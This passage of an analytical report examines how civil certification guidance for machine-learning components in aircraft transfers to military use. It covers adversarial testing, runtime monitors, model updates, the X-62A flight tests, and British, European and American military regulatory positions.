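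One likely example is the objective to verify that the model is stable throughout its ODD. For a network that processes images, the developer can test a sample of images or prove stability around a few of them, but neither method covers the whole ODD.

EASA does not appear to have replied directly. In its concept paper, published a few months before the criticism, it had already conceded that the theoretical bounds are weak and that formal methods work only locally. The closest thing to a defence is in the MLEAP summary, where Belkacem and colleagues conclude from their experiments that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness are applicable in practice. The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer can always do some work towards an objective and record it, which makes the objective applicable, without being able to show that the property holds everywhere.

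This leaves much to the authority's judgement. EASA can decide case by case how much testing is enough, drawing on staff who have worked with several manufacturers. An air force that adopts only the text has no clear way to tell when a developer has met the objectives. It would do better to state openly which objectives it will accept on test evidence alone, and how much evidence it wants.

### Why the statistics fail against an enemy

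All the sample sizes above assume that inputs in service resemble those in the test set. Suppose a network always fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up one in a million of the conditions from which the developer draws test samples. A test with 300,000 samples has a 74% chance of containing no such input. In that case the network passes, and the developer correctly reports 95% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. An enemy who discovers that input can make the network fail every time by presenting it repeatedly. The developer's calculation is still correct, but only for inputs drawn at random from the test conditions.

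A developer can allow for limited changes between testing and service. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in service as in the test conditions, the failure rate in service is at most c times as high. A decoy that becomes 1,000 times as common could therefore raise a limit of one failure in 100,000 to one in 100. If the enemy builds a decoy that did not exist in the test conditions, no finite c applies, so the test gives no limit, and a bigger test set drawn from the same conditions doesn't help.

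Formal proofs are more reliable against an adversary because they do not depend on how often each input occurs. If a developer has proved that a collision avoidance network responds correctly for all positions and speeds in a range, a hostile pilot cannot defeat it with an unusual combination inside that range. The pilot could still fly outside the range or broadcast a false position. But nobody can produce such proofs for most of the functions where an air force most needs them, such as target recognition.

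### What adversarial testing adds

EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions. For robustness, it asks for tests with unusual conditions, inputs outside the expected range, and "adversarial" cases, which the tester designs to disrupt the model instead of deriving them from requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the underlying weakness, that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, as a major failure mode.

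Random noise is a poor way to find this weakness. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one unit moves the network's score by 0.05, up for some pixels and down for others. If noise changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses the directions so that all the effects add up, the same 0.01 change per pixel moves the score by 5, which is 100 times as much. A developer who tests only with noise could record excellent stability and miss the weakness.

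Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the model fail instead of relying on chance to find them. EASA suggests using tools that look for the most damaging input, much as an attacker would, then adding the results to the training data and retraining the model. *Formal and Practical Elements* also describes adaptive stress testing, which trains a second program to find likely ways for a system to fail in simulation. This method would need some adjustment for military use, since an enemy may choose an unlikely way to make the system fail.

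Civil and military users can mean different things by "adversarial". For the refuelling network, de Cacqueray and colleagues give clouds and a boom that hides the receiver as examples of noise and adversarial inputs, although clouds are not a deliberate attempt to deceive the system. For target recognition, they call for adversarial examples that represent the enemy's countermeasures. Unless the air force specified which kind it wanted, a supplier could meet a requirement for "adversarial testing" by testing only for bad weather.

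Tests that alter pixels are also only a rough guide to what an enemy can do. The enemy usually has no access to the image inside the drone and must work with paint, netting, heat sources or jammers. This makes the attack harder, because a physical disguise has to keep working as the drone's angle and distance change. But the enemy can also make large changes, and a decoy can alter the whole object. An air force therefore needs one team to attack the software and another to build physical decoys and fly the sensor against them.

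A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness and gives the developer an example to correct, but a failed attack shows only that one team, with its own methods, time and knowledge of the model, did not find a weakness. A formula like 3/n cannot convert a month of failed attacks into a failure probability, because the attempts are not random samples of what an enemy might try. The most useful record describes the team's access to the model, its methods and how long it worked, so that a commander can compare that team with the likely enemy.

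Retraining against the attacks can also use up test data. The retrained network is a new model and may be less accurate on ordinary images, so the developer has to test it again. If the developer used the earlier test results to decide what to change, the old test set is no longer independent. An air force with very few real images of an enemy launcher may have enough for only one independent test.

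## Installing the model in an aircraft, limiting its errors and updating it

At the end of the first V, the developer has a tested model running on the computers used to train it. The second V covers moving the model onto the aircraft's hardware and checking that it behaves the same way there. An air force could probably adopt this half of the civil process with fewer changes than the first, because most of it is ordinary software and hardware engineering. Testing will not catch every error, so developers also build conventional monitors and backups around the model.

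### Converting the model

The developer starts by writing requirements for the installed model, including its memory, processing power and the longest time it may take to produce an output. If a camera delivers 25 images a second and the system must process each one before the next arrives, the network has 40 milliseconds per image. The developer also sets a tolerance for how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. EASA wants any new requirement that arises during this work to go back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

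Next, the developer freezes the model. This turns the weights into constants, removes the parts used only in training and converts the rest into a format that the aircraft's software can run. These steps should not change the outputs, but making the model smaller or faster can change them.

For example, a developer may replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. A unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 will typically be off by about 0.07, because most of the rounding errors cancel, but it could be off by almost 4 if they all add up. EASA accepts a change of arithmetic at this stage if the outputs stay within the tolerance. If a change affects the model's behaviour or performance, the developer has to return to the first V to deal with it.

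The two versions can have the same average score and still behave differently. If each gets 98% of 10,000 test images right, each makes 200 errors, and if no image is in both sets of errors, the versions disagree on 400 images. A developer can find these differences by comparing the outputs image by image. EASA suggests running the same test set again and expects that developers will also need methods such as formal verification.

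The developer then repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the installed model. A developer who tests all the model's properties on the flight hardware can skip a separate analysis of how that hardware differs from the training computers. The developer also tests the model while it is connected to its actual sensors and neighbouring systems.

As a final check on completeness, EASA asks for performance results covering every pair of ODD parameters. This is far easier than covering every combination, since the ten conditions in the earlier example gave ten billion combinations but have only 4,500 pairs of intervals. Testing only pairs is reasonable for civil use, but an enemy could exploit the combinations left untested. For example, a target recognition model could pass tests with decoys in snow, decoys at night and snow at night without being tested on a decoy in snow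 at night.

### Handing over to the conventional standards

The machine learning constituent (MLC) marks the boundary between the new standard and the old ones. SAE International and EUROCAE say an MLC can either contain several software and hardware items or be part of a single item that also contains conventional code. In the refuelling example, the developer could build the image resizer, the network and the final scaling step as three items inside one MLC, or put the MLC inside one larger program.

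| Work | Main guidance |
|---|---|
| Defining the function, its hazards and the MLC's requirements | ARP4754B and ARP4761A |
| Preparing data, training the model and specifying its installation | ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) |
| Writing and testing the code that runs the model | DO-178C |
| Designing custom chips to run it | DO-254 |
| Testing the complete system | ARP4754B |

The second V restores much of the traceability lost in machine learning. Once the developer has a final description of the model, a programmer can treat it as a detailed specification and trace each line of code to an operation in it. Reviewers can then check that the code implements the described model and does nothing else. The quality of the model itself is assessed in the first V.

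EASA expects its existing guidance to cover most of this work, including multicore processors. Graphics processors are an exception, because tasks running on them can interfere with one another in complex ways and their timing can vary. An air force that wants a large image network on a drone may well choose such a processor, and would need its own rules until civil ones exist. Military experience with the second V is harder to find. De Cacqueray and colleagues list its three processes (designing the implementation, building and checking the items, and integrating them), but their two examples stop at the end of the first V.

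### Monitors and backups

A runtime monitor is a conventional component that checks a learned one in flight and limits or replaces its output. The best-known civil standard for runtime monitors is ASTM F3269, from the American standards body ASTM International. The 2017 version covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes a design in which simpler parts that developers can fully assure surround a function that they cannot fully assure. One part checks the incoming data, another checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and a switch can transfer control to a backup.

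The monitor's task can be simpler than the network's. For example, checking whether an aircraft is too low is much easier than finding a runway in a picture. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a related safeguard, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers built it for pilots who lose consciousness or become distracted, but the same kind of check could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

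The idea of using monitors is more settled than the civil guidance on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors among the methods that EASA is still exploring as acceptable evidence. EASA and Daedalean also studied monitors for visual traffic detection, in which a network detects other aircraft in camera images and conventional software tracks them.

### A landing system with a monitor

Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position relative to the correct descent path, and the autopilot follows its output. The safety assessment rates undetected wrong guidance as hazardous, which makes the function DAL B. EASA will not yet accept a learned component at that level.

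The developer adds a monitor that compares the network's position estimate with one from satellite navigation and a radio altimeter. If the two disagree by too much for two seconds, the monitor disconnects the network and the autopilot starts a go-around, a standard climb away from the runway. The developer builds the monitor and the go-around logic to DAL B. A network error that the monitor catches now causes only an unnecessary go-around, which the assessment might rate as minor. For a DAL B function, ARP4754B allows one of two independent items to be as low as DAL D if its failure has no worse than a minor effect, so the network could then be DAL D.

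EASA's ban on lowering levels inside an MLC does not obviously prevent this, because the monitor is outside the MLC. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that EASA does not lower the level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the monitor catches the dangerous errors in time and does not fail for the same reasons as the network.

The backup needs enough height to recover the aircraft. If an error makes the aircraft descend at 1,500 feet per minute, it loses 25 feet every second. It drops 50 feet in the two seconds the monitor takes to confirm the disagreement, and another 50 if the backup then slows the descent steadily to level flight over four seconds. The monitor therefore cannot prevent a crash if the error begins less than about 100 feet above the ground. The developer would have to make the system hand control to the pilot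 above that height or find another safeguard for the last few seconds.

Independence between the network's failures and the monitor's matters even more. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous error goes undetected once in ten million approaches. But if 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, one goes undetected about once in 100,000 approaches, which is 100 times as often. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would hardly change this rate.

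Such shared causes can be hard to spot. For example, the developer may have used satellite positions to label the training images. If those positions contained a consistent error, the network would learn it, and a monitor that checked the network against positions with the same error would not detect it. A monitor that is itself a neural network is especially likely to fail on the same inputs as the network it checks, as when both of ADIMA's networks failed on the unfamiliar green lamp.

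False alarms are another drawback. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of good approaches, there will be about ten false alarms for every real error. Pilots may then start to ignore or disconnect the monitor.

An enemy could cause such false alarms deliberately by jamming satellite navigation, which would make the monitor reject good guidance. An air force could give the monitor other sources, such as inertial sensors and a terrain map, but some functions have no suitable independent check. In target recognition, for example, no simple rule can distinguish a missile launcher from a good decoy. A conventional monitor can limit where a mistake does harm by rejecting targets outside a permitted area or near a hospital on a map. It cannot make the label more reliable, because it cannot recognise that a vehicle in the permitted area is a bus.

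### The first civil approvals

Daedalean's traffic detection seemed likely to be among the first learned systems approved for civil aircraft, but the expected date kept moving. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four planned audits, and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. The system had two versions, for aeroplanes and helicopters, both at DAL C. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager then said that a traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026. No approval appears to have been publicly announced by early December.

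The other candidate was runway overrun alerting, which warns pilots that they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected it to come before traffic detection. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, but this was probably not the AI certification that Dubois expected. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers to "predictive algorithms" and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system energy-based, but neither mentions machine learning. The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, specifies energy-based calculations of where the aircraft will stop, which conventional software can do without machine learning.

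The paperwork for Collins Aerospace's cruising altitude adviser has got further. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the adviser's issue paper applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. But the issue paper is an agreement about evidence, not an approval of the finished product.

An air force that adopts the civil texts therefore has no published example of a learned component at DAL C that passed, so it cannot see how much evidence satisfied an experienced authority. Some of that knowledge may reach military projects through companies. ASDNews (2025) reported that Destinus had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus plans to keep developing civil systems while using Daedalean's technology for interceptor seekers and for navigation without satellites. Navigation without satellites would remove the source that the monitor in the landing example relies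 on.

### Why an update needs new evidence

Daedalean locks its model before installing it, so it doesn't learn in flight. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company can use new data to improve the model and periodically load the improved version as an update. Under the civil process, each update is a new model that needs its own evidence.

After a small change to conventional software, engineers can often limit retesting because they can trace which functions depend on the changed lines. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the developer has to retest the model in the old conditions as well as any new ones, convert it again and repeat the tests on flight hardware.

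Bezzecchi and colleagues report that even if the model is unchanged, a change to the processor or development environment requires an analysis of which objectives the developer must meet again, and that earlier certification does not automatically carry over. EASA requires the developer to keep the model, datasets and data-processing tools under version control. This would help an air force investigate a bad update and return to the previous version.

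Frequent updates can make test data a bottleneck. In the earlier example, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point took 38,000 independent images. An air force that updated a model every week and used a fresh test set each time would need about two million images a year. It could reuse old images to check that the model had not lost earlier abilities, but they could not serve indefinitely as an independent test.

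De Cacqueray and colleagues consider offline retraining, followed by a new certification or qualification, as one way to respond to new threats. They warn that military updates may come more often than is typical in civil aviation, so the framework in ARP6983/ED-324 may need adjusting, but they do not propose a specific change.

The authority could approve the update process in advance, agreeing which parts of the model may change, which tests every new version must pass and when a change is large enough to need a full review. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows manufacturers of AI-based medical devices to seek approval for such plans. An air force could adopt such a plan without waiting for the civil committee, since it answers to its own airworthiness authority. The plan would work best for expected changes, such as a new paint scheme on a known vehicle. It would give little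 confidence in a model retrained to recognise an entirely new weapon from a few poor images.

A fixed monitor can also reduce the work of updating a model. If the safety case relies on a conventional monitor that keeps the aircraft away from the ground, developers can change the learned part more freely, as long as the monitor still covers everything the new version might do. They must also test whether the new version performs its mission, because a model can stay within the monitor's limits and still miss its targets.

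Authorities also need to know when an update is necessary. EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of life cycle assurance, finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. Part of the problem for an air force is that it may not find out whether its model was right. An airline can compare a predicted landing position with the actual one after each flight, but a drone may never return to the place where its model labelled a truck as a launcher.

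### The X-62A flight tests

The US Air Force has flown learned software that changed much faster than civil practice would allow. In December 2022, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, learned agents began flying the X-62A in simulated air combat. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates this aircraft, a modified two-seat F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Developers had trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which ARP6983/ED-324 excludes.

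The Air Force cleared the agents for supervised test flights, a much narrower permission than approval for service. The team tested them first in simulation and then in the air against simulated opponents, and found some differences between the two, as it had expected. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose engagements. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

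Safety pilots on board could switch off the agents at any time. The X-62A, originally designed to imitate the handling of other aircraft, also disconnects the experimental controls and returns to its normal ones automatically if it exceeds set limits. This structure is much like the one in ASTM F3269, which has a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup, but it adds a trained human as another monitor.

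DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. This shows that a military test organisation can change software between flights when the protection around it is strong enough. The count does not measure how often the team retrained the agents, because new weights are data, not lines of code.

The safety pilots did not have to switch off the agents during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, a perfect record would show with 95% confidence only that safety pilots would have to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights. The software was not identical, so the flights were not repeated tests of one system. They are evidence that the safeguards made the tests acceptably safe, but much weaker evidence that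 the agents could fly safely without them. DARPA did not publish the results of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agents fought.

To copy this arrangement, an air force that had read about it would still need an aircraft with a dependable way to disconnect the agent, and pilots trained to recognise a bad manoeuvre early enough to stop it. The FAA's roadmap recommends using experimental aircraft to gain early experience with AI, so the approach has some civil support, but only as a step towards approval.

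### From safety pilots to uncrewed aircraft

In 2024 the Air Force began modifying six more F-16s for autonomy tests, again with pilots on board. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is also developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October.

The Air Force separates the software that keeps these aircraft flying from the software that carries out the mission. It chose Collins Aerospace to supply the mission software for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI for Anduril's, with a common government-owned interface. In principle, a supplier can then update tactics without changing the flight controls, and the Air Force can replace one supplier's software with another's. Mission software does not have to be learned, because conventional code can handle much of route following and formation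 keeping, so the first flights do not show that the Air Force has approved learned agents for combat.

Without a pilot, the X-62A loses its last safeguard. A remote operator can do some of the pilot's job, but not if an enemy jams the link. The aircraft then depends on its automatic monitor and backup, and the backup may be much less safe in war than on a test range. Levelling off and climbing prevents a collision with the ground, but over enemy territory it could bring the aircraft into view of a missile battery.

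## How Western military authorities use the civil guidance

Western air forces should find the civil guidance easier to use than anyone else, because their manufacturers helped write it and Capdevila Llompart lists the US Department of Defense among the participants in the joint committee. If part of the guidance doesn't transfer to military use even for them, it probably wouldn't for a rival either. But Western military bodies have so far published little on the subject. The main texts are a five-page British notice, an American advisory of about two pages and a long European discussion paper.

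### The British notice

The clearest official use of the civil texts is the UK Military Aviation Authority's regulatory notice RN/2025/04, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, dated 10 October 2025. It covers AI in systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It took effect immediately as guidance for every organisation the authority regulates.

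The authority treats AI as one more way to build a system, so a developer must still supply enough evidence, of the right kind, for the level of assurance required. Like the civil committee, it sees low-level requirements and their verification as the main difficulty. It concedes that it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about solving this problem without architectural mitigation. It has no list of activities that would make a learned component acceptable by itself, so something else in the aircraft has to limit the harm from the component's errors.

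For an aircraft that needs military certification, the applicant raises a Military Certification Review Item, modelled on EASA's civil version, and agrees the approach with the authority. The notice lists four sources that can help the applicant write the item. The first is EASA's roadmap, together with Issue 2 of the concept paper, and the second is the joint committee's standard. The third is AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). The fourth is a set of objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body.

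None of the four is compulsory, and the authority does not rank them or say which EASA objectives matter most. Two applicants could therefore propose quite different selections. The joint standard was also still in draft. The review items will show how much evidence is enough, but outsiders generally don't see them.

The UK left EASA at the end of 2020, so its military authority is recommending the guidance of a foreign civil agency. It needed no agreement with EASA to do this. Among the Western cases, the UK's position is closest to that of an outside air force, although British companies still have far better access to the people who write the guidance.

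The authority's technical advice follows the civil limits closely. Early applications should use the most suitable training methods, such as supervised learning from large, high-quality datasets. After training, the model should stay fixed and work within a defined ODD, with conventional monitors to limit the whole system's behaviour. The authority expects software that adapts in service to be very hard to certify for safety-related functions. EASA restricts learned components to DAL C and below, but the authority only advises designers to make the learned part less critical where they can. An applicant could therefore propose a more critical use that EASA would currently refuse.

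If a learned component replaces older software or a human decision, the developer has to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the developer may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. This test is sensible for civil flying but risky for combat. Suppose a helicopter's existing warning system misses 4% of obstacles in all weather. A learned replacement misses 1% in clear air and 12% in fog, and 20% of obstacles appear in fog. The replacement misses 3.2% overall, so it passes a test based on the average, even though it misses three times as many obstacles in fog as the old system. An enemy who discovered this weakness could use smoke to create similar conditions.

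For uncrewed aircraft that don't need certification, the authority decides how closely to examine each one based on its technical features, its intended use and the risk to the lives of people not operating it. A drone with a neural network on board may therefore need less evidence to fly over open sea than over a city. If the drone's software adapts in flight, the authority expects a gap in the assurance, which the operator may have to cover with a safety net, a manual override, a kill switch or limits on where the drone flies.

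The authority also allows for projects that cannot comply, either because no suitable standard exists or because the AI is too unpredictable. The developer can then argue from basic safety principles in the aircraft's safety case. The evidence comes from trials, tests, analysis and monitoring in service for signs that the system is less safe than expected. The developer should plan for the possibility that the AI will behave abnormally. But the authority warns that testing cannot replace development assurance. This route gives a military project more freedom than a civil one, but it relies heavily on whoever judges the argument.

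The notice does not appear to cover target recognition, because a network that labels objects for an operator does not affect the flight path, the propulsion or the aircraft's safety features. The civil method similarly assigns such a network to DAL E. The Ministry of Defence has a separate policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, which applies more widely and supplies the ethical principles that the notice cites. Any assurance for target recognition would have to come from JSP 936 or from the contract.

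### The shared European requirements

Most European states use the civil rules indirectly, through shared military requirements based on them. In 2008 the board of the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU states, decided to create a forum of national military airworthiness authorities. The forum wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which are military versions of EASA's rules for the organisations that design, build and maintain aircraft. States can choose whether to adopt them. Germany has its own version, DEMAR, under which a procurement office holds the military type certificate, a role the manufacturer would have in civil aviation.

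Outside Europe, Australia modelled its Defence Aviation Safety Regulation on the EMARs in 2016. European civil rules thus reached Australia's air force through a military forum. Australia is a friendly state with many Western aircraft, but an unfriendly state could use the same method because the EMARs are public.

The EMARs mainly govern organisations and procedures. For the technical content of a certificate, authorities can turn to the European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC), which De Cacqueray and colleagues describe as a guide that maps existing military and civil standards to a common set of broad criteria. An authority uses the guide to assemble the requirements for a new aircraft. For example, the authority might satisfy one criterion with an EASA specification and another with an American military standard.

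This structure has an obvious place for guidance on machine learning, but nobody has written it yet. In 2023 Capdevila Llompart found that the forum had not started on the subject, because it mostly adapts civil legislation and none existed for machine learning. Three years later, EASA's rules are still in draft. If the forum keeps waiting for civil rules to adapt, European air forces will get shared requirements for machine learning some years after the airlines do.

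### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The fullest European statement is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from defence companies, universities and ministries. EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024, and the agency published it in May 2025. It is not binding and is presented as food for thought.

The white paper adopts the W-shaped process from EASA and the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 almost unchanged. Its main change is to widen the "machine learning constituent" to an "AI constituent", so that the process also covers symbolic AI, where developers manage rules and expert knowledge instead of datasets. It also sketches a hybrid of machine learning and symbolic AI. For AI built into aircraft, it recommends starting from EASA's Issue 2, with the changes needed for military aircraft and weapons.

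Those changes are considerable, because an enemy can alter the ODD on purpose. In the white paper's example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A model on a fighter aircraft can no longer distinguish them from the background, so engineers have to retrain it before the next day's mission. The European Defence Agency concedes that repeating the original process could take too long.

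Its answer is "incremental qualification", in which developers would test each new version in controlled conditions, introduce it gradually and feed back results from missions. The authorities who approve the aircraft would help decide how much safety evidence to give up for speed. The white paper identifies the right problem but does not specify which tests an overnight update may skip. It also does not explain how developers would get test images of the batteries, which have been under their new camouflage for only a few hours and which the side that needs the images cannot see.

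The white paper also predicts less reliance on development assurance and more on runtime assurance, the use of monitors and backups in service. As systems become more autonomous, developers can check less of their behaviour in advance, so they must rely more on monitors. This approach agrees with the British advice but suits the white paper's own example poorly. A monitor might detect that the images are unfamiliar, but it could not identify the missile battery that the model had missed.

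The white paper contradicts itself on deception. Its camouflage example treats deception as an urgent reason to change the civil process. A later passage calls tanks painted pink to fool a model a very remote concern, arguing that military AI cannot yet do more basic things, such as drive a vehicle across country without GPS. The two passages probably come from different members of a large working group. The camouflage example is more convincing, because an enemy needs no special knowledge of AI to use cut branches as camouflage.

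Some of the recommendations have no real civil counterpart, because an airline has little reason to ask whether the supplier of its machine learning software might side with an enemy. The white paper draws on EICACS, an EU-funded project on collaborative air combat, for a list of 15 hazards to national sovereignty, including dependence on foreign technology and loss of control over computing infrastructure. EICACS would let a developer use a foreign AI tool if an independent monitor could detect unintended behaviour, such as an attack through a weakness in the tool. The European Defence Agency wants measures of this risk for common software for training models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, both of which began at American companies.

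The white paper also gives military buyers a role in judging risk that airlines do not have in civil certification. It proposes that military staff take part in a technical risk assessment before the critical design review, when a project settles its detailed design. It lists 45 properties, from accuracy to recoverability, that could help them measure whether a safeguard has worked. The buyer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

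The least developed part covers aircraft that must satisfy both civil and military rules. It consists of five brief notes, including one on how to permit the use of AI in peacetime. This is a practical question for most air forces, because their aircraft spend nearly all their time in peacetime airspace.

### The Munich thesis

Capdevila Llompart's 2023 thesis at the Technical University of Munich approached the same question by applying an early version of EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 to a single hypothetical system, an aid for air-to-air refuelling. One neural network finds the receiver aircraft in a camera image and identifies its type. A second locates key points, such as the wingtips. Conventional software then calculates where the fuel intake is and indicates whether the boom operator should move the boom left, right, up or down. The operator makes the decision, so the system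 is Level 1B.

The safety assessment found ten ways the system could fail. Nine are minor, because the operator would notice and align the boom by eye. The tenth is major, because the system gives wrong guidance that looks right, and the boom could hit the receiver if the operator reacts slowly. Capdevila Llompart assigned this failure to the conventional software, which therefore gets DAL C, and left the networks at DAL D.

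That split seems to assign the networks too low a level. The conventional software calculates the guidance from the aircraft type and key points that the networks supply, and according to the thesis, a wrong type leads to wrong guidance. An error in the networks could therefore cause the major failure without any fault in the conventional software. Unless something independent caught the error, the networks would probably need DAL C as well, which requires several objectives that are optional at DAL D.

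The performance requirement has a similar weakness. The first network must detect and identify aircraft with at least 95% accuracy, and the camera takes at least ten pictures a second. At those minimums, the network would be wrong about once every two seconds. Software that tracks the aircraft from frame to frame can remove isolated errors, but not a run of errors with a common cause, such as glare on the lens.

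From this exercise, Capdevila Llompart concluded that the civil guidelines are "necessary but not sufficient" and listed the gaps:

| Part of EASA's guidance | Gap for military aircraft |
|---|---|
| Describing the application | Aircraft roles differ too much for one general concept of operations |
| Safety assessment | The mission may justify accepting more risk |
| Information security | Deliberate attacks are more likely and more varied |
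| Ethics | The laws of war and humanitarian law also apply |
| Learning assurance | Data may be secret, or the enemy's data unavailable |
| Human factors | Mission operators, special displays and heavier workloads change how people use the system |

To fill these gaps, the thesis proposes a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG), in which member states commit to common technical or procedural standards. It would have six parts, one for each gap. The first would divide equipment into general avionics, mission systems and weapon systems. General avionics would follow the civil approach, while weapon systems would need extra scrutiny under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The safety part would allow a project that could not meet civil limits to use the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882E instead. Other parts would cover poisoned training data, ways to train on data that its owners cannot share,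 and possibly new levels of autonomy for aircraft with a mission operator as well as a pilot.

The three-way division is probably the most useful idea, because it would stop a project from relying on a weapon system's civil grade alone. But the STANAG remains a proposal in a master's thesis. NATO's industrial advisers had begun work on a certification standard for responsible AI by 2023, but Capdevila Llompart learned from people involved that it included no safety-critical airborne system.

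The case study also gives only limited support to the list of gaps. Capdevila Llompart considered several functions and chose one that EASA's guidance already covered. This ruled out formation flying and missile avoidance, which would use reinforcement learning. Target recognition was excluded because it is not critical to flight safety. The chosen function, refuelling, involves friendly aircraft, accessible data and no lethal force, so it could hardly test the gaps on enemy attacks, secret data and the laws of war. Those gaps rest on general reasoning, which is sound but does not depend on the case study. Nobody built the system, so the thesis provides little evidence on whether a developer could meet the objectives for training and testing.

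### A neural network already in service

The thesis also describes the A400M's missile warner, which contains a neural network that classifies infrared images as missile threats. The network was trained with supervised learning on recorded images with missile signals added. The equipment met the civil requirements for large aeroplanes, and the assessors checked its software against DO-178 without treating the training data specially. So a learned component has already passed certification on a large military aircraft.

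The certificate shows that the warner does not endanger the aircraft's normal flight, but it provides little evidence about whether the network recognises missiles. That evidence came from a separate demonstration against the contract's performance requirements. For that demonstration, the developers trained the network further on missile types named in the contract.

Capdevila Llompart calls this last step qualification and places it after civil and military certification. For an imagined system that evades missiles automatically, the civil authority would want proof that it never manoeuvres or releases flares by mistake in civil airspace, which the crew might ensure by switching it off there. The military authority would check that its manoeuvres stay within the aircraft's limits. The customer would then set a required survival rate against particular missiles.

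Western air forces therefore already have a way, through qualification, to demand evidence on mission performance, which the civil method leaves out. Qualification is done project by project, under contracts that are usually secret, so an air force that copied only the public texts would miss it. It also protects third parties only weakly, because a customer may specify how many missile launchers a network must find without limiting how many buses it can misidentify as launchers.

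### What the Airbus paper concludes

De Cacqueray and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict than the thesis. They consider learning assurance highly relevant to military products and find that the civil process could apply to both of their examples, with adaptations for secrecy, hostile conditions and faster updates. The two verdicts are compatible because De Cacqueray and colleagues did not study information security, ethics or human factors, which account for half of the gaps identified in the thesis.

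The agreement between these European sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Capdevila Llompart co-wrote the Airbus paper. Ribas de Amaral, another co-author, helped write the white paper, to which de Cacqueray contributed. Monzon Diaz of Airbus supervised the thesis, contributed to the white paper and reviewed the Airbus paper. Airbus also belongs to the committee that is writing the standard. These people are well informed, but they are largely one group, and their company would save money if civil and military authorities accepted the same evidence. The British notice is better evidence that the guidance transfers, because it comes from a regulator.

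### The American position

The US services share a Department of Defense airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. It contains criteria, standards and methods of compliance for all crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Each service uses it to define a certification basis, the set of criteria that a particular aircraft must meet. The handbook is guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement. Under USAF procedure, a compliance report refers the approving official to the evidence and to the hazards and risks from any criterion that the aircraft fails to meet.

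The handbook dates from 2014, before most aircraft programmes had to deal with learned components, though Dayton Aerospace, an American consultancy, lists a ninth change notice from November 2024. The US Air Force addressed machine learning in an advisory to its programme offices, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022). "Complex functions" is its term for neural networks and similar software that learns or adapts. According to the advisory, such functions typically do not meet all the verification expectations in Section 15 of the handbook, which covers computer systems and software. An office that wants to use one for a safety-critical function should consult the Air Force's experts early, and may need a special architecture and its own tailored set of standards and methods.

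The conclusion resembles the British one, but the advisory gives developers much less help. It refers only to the handbook and a 2017 Air Force circular, and to no text from EASA or the joint committee. It sets no objectives for training data or generalisation. It also describes learned functions in general as non-deterministic, which is not true of models that stay fixed after training. The British authority separates fixed models from adaptive ones.

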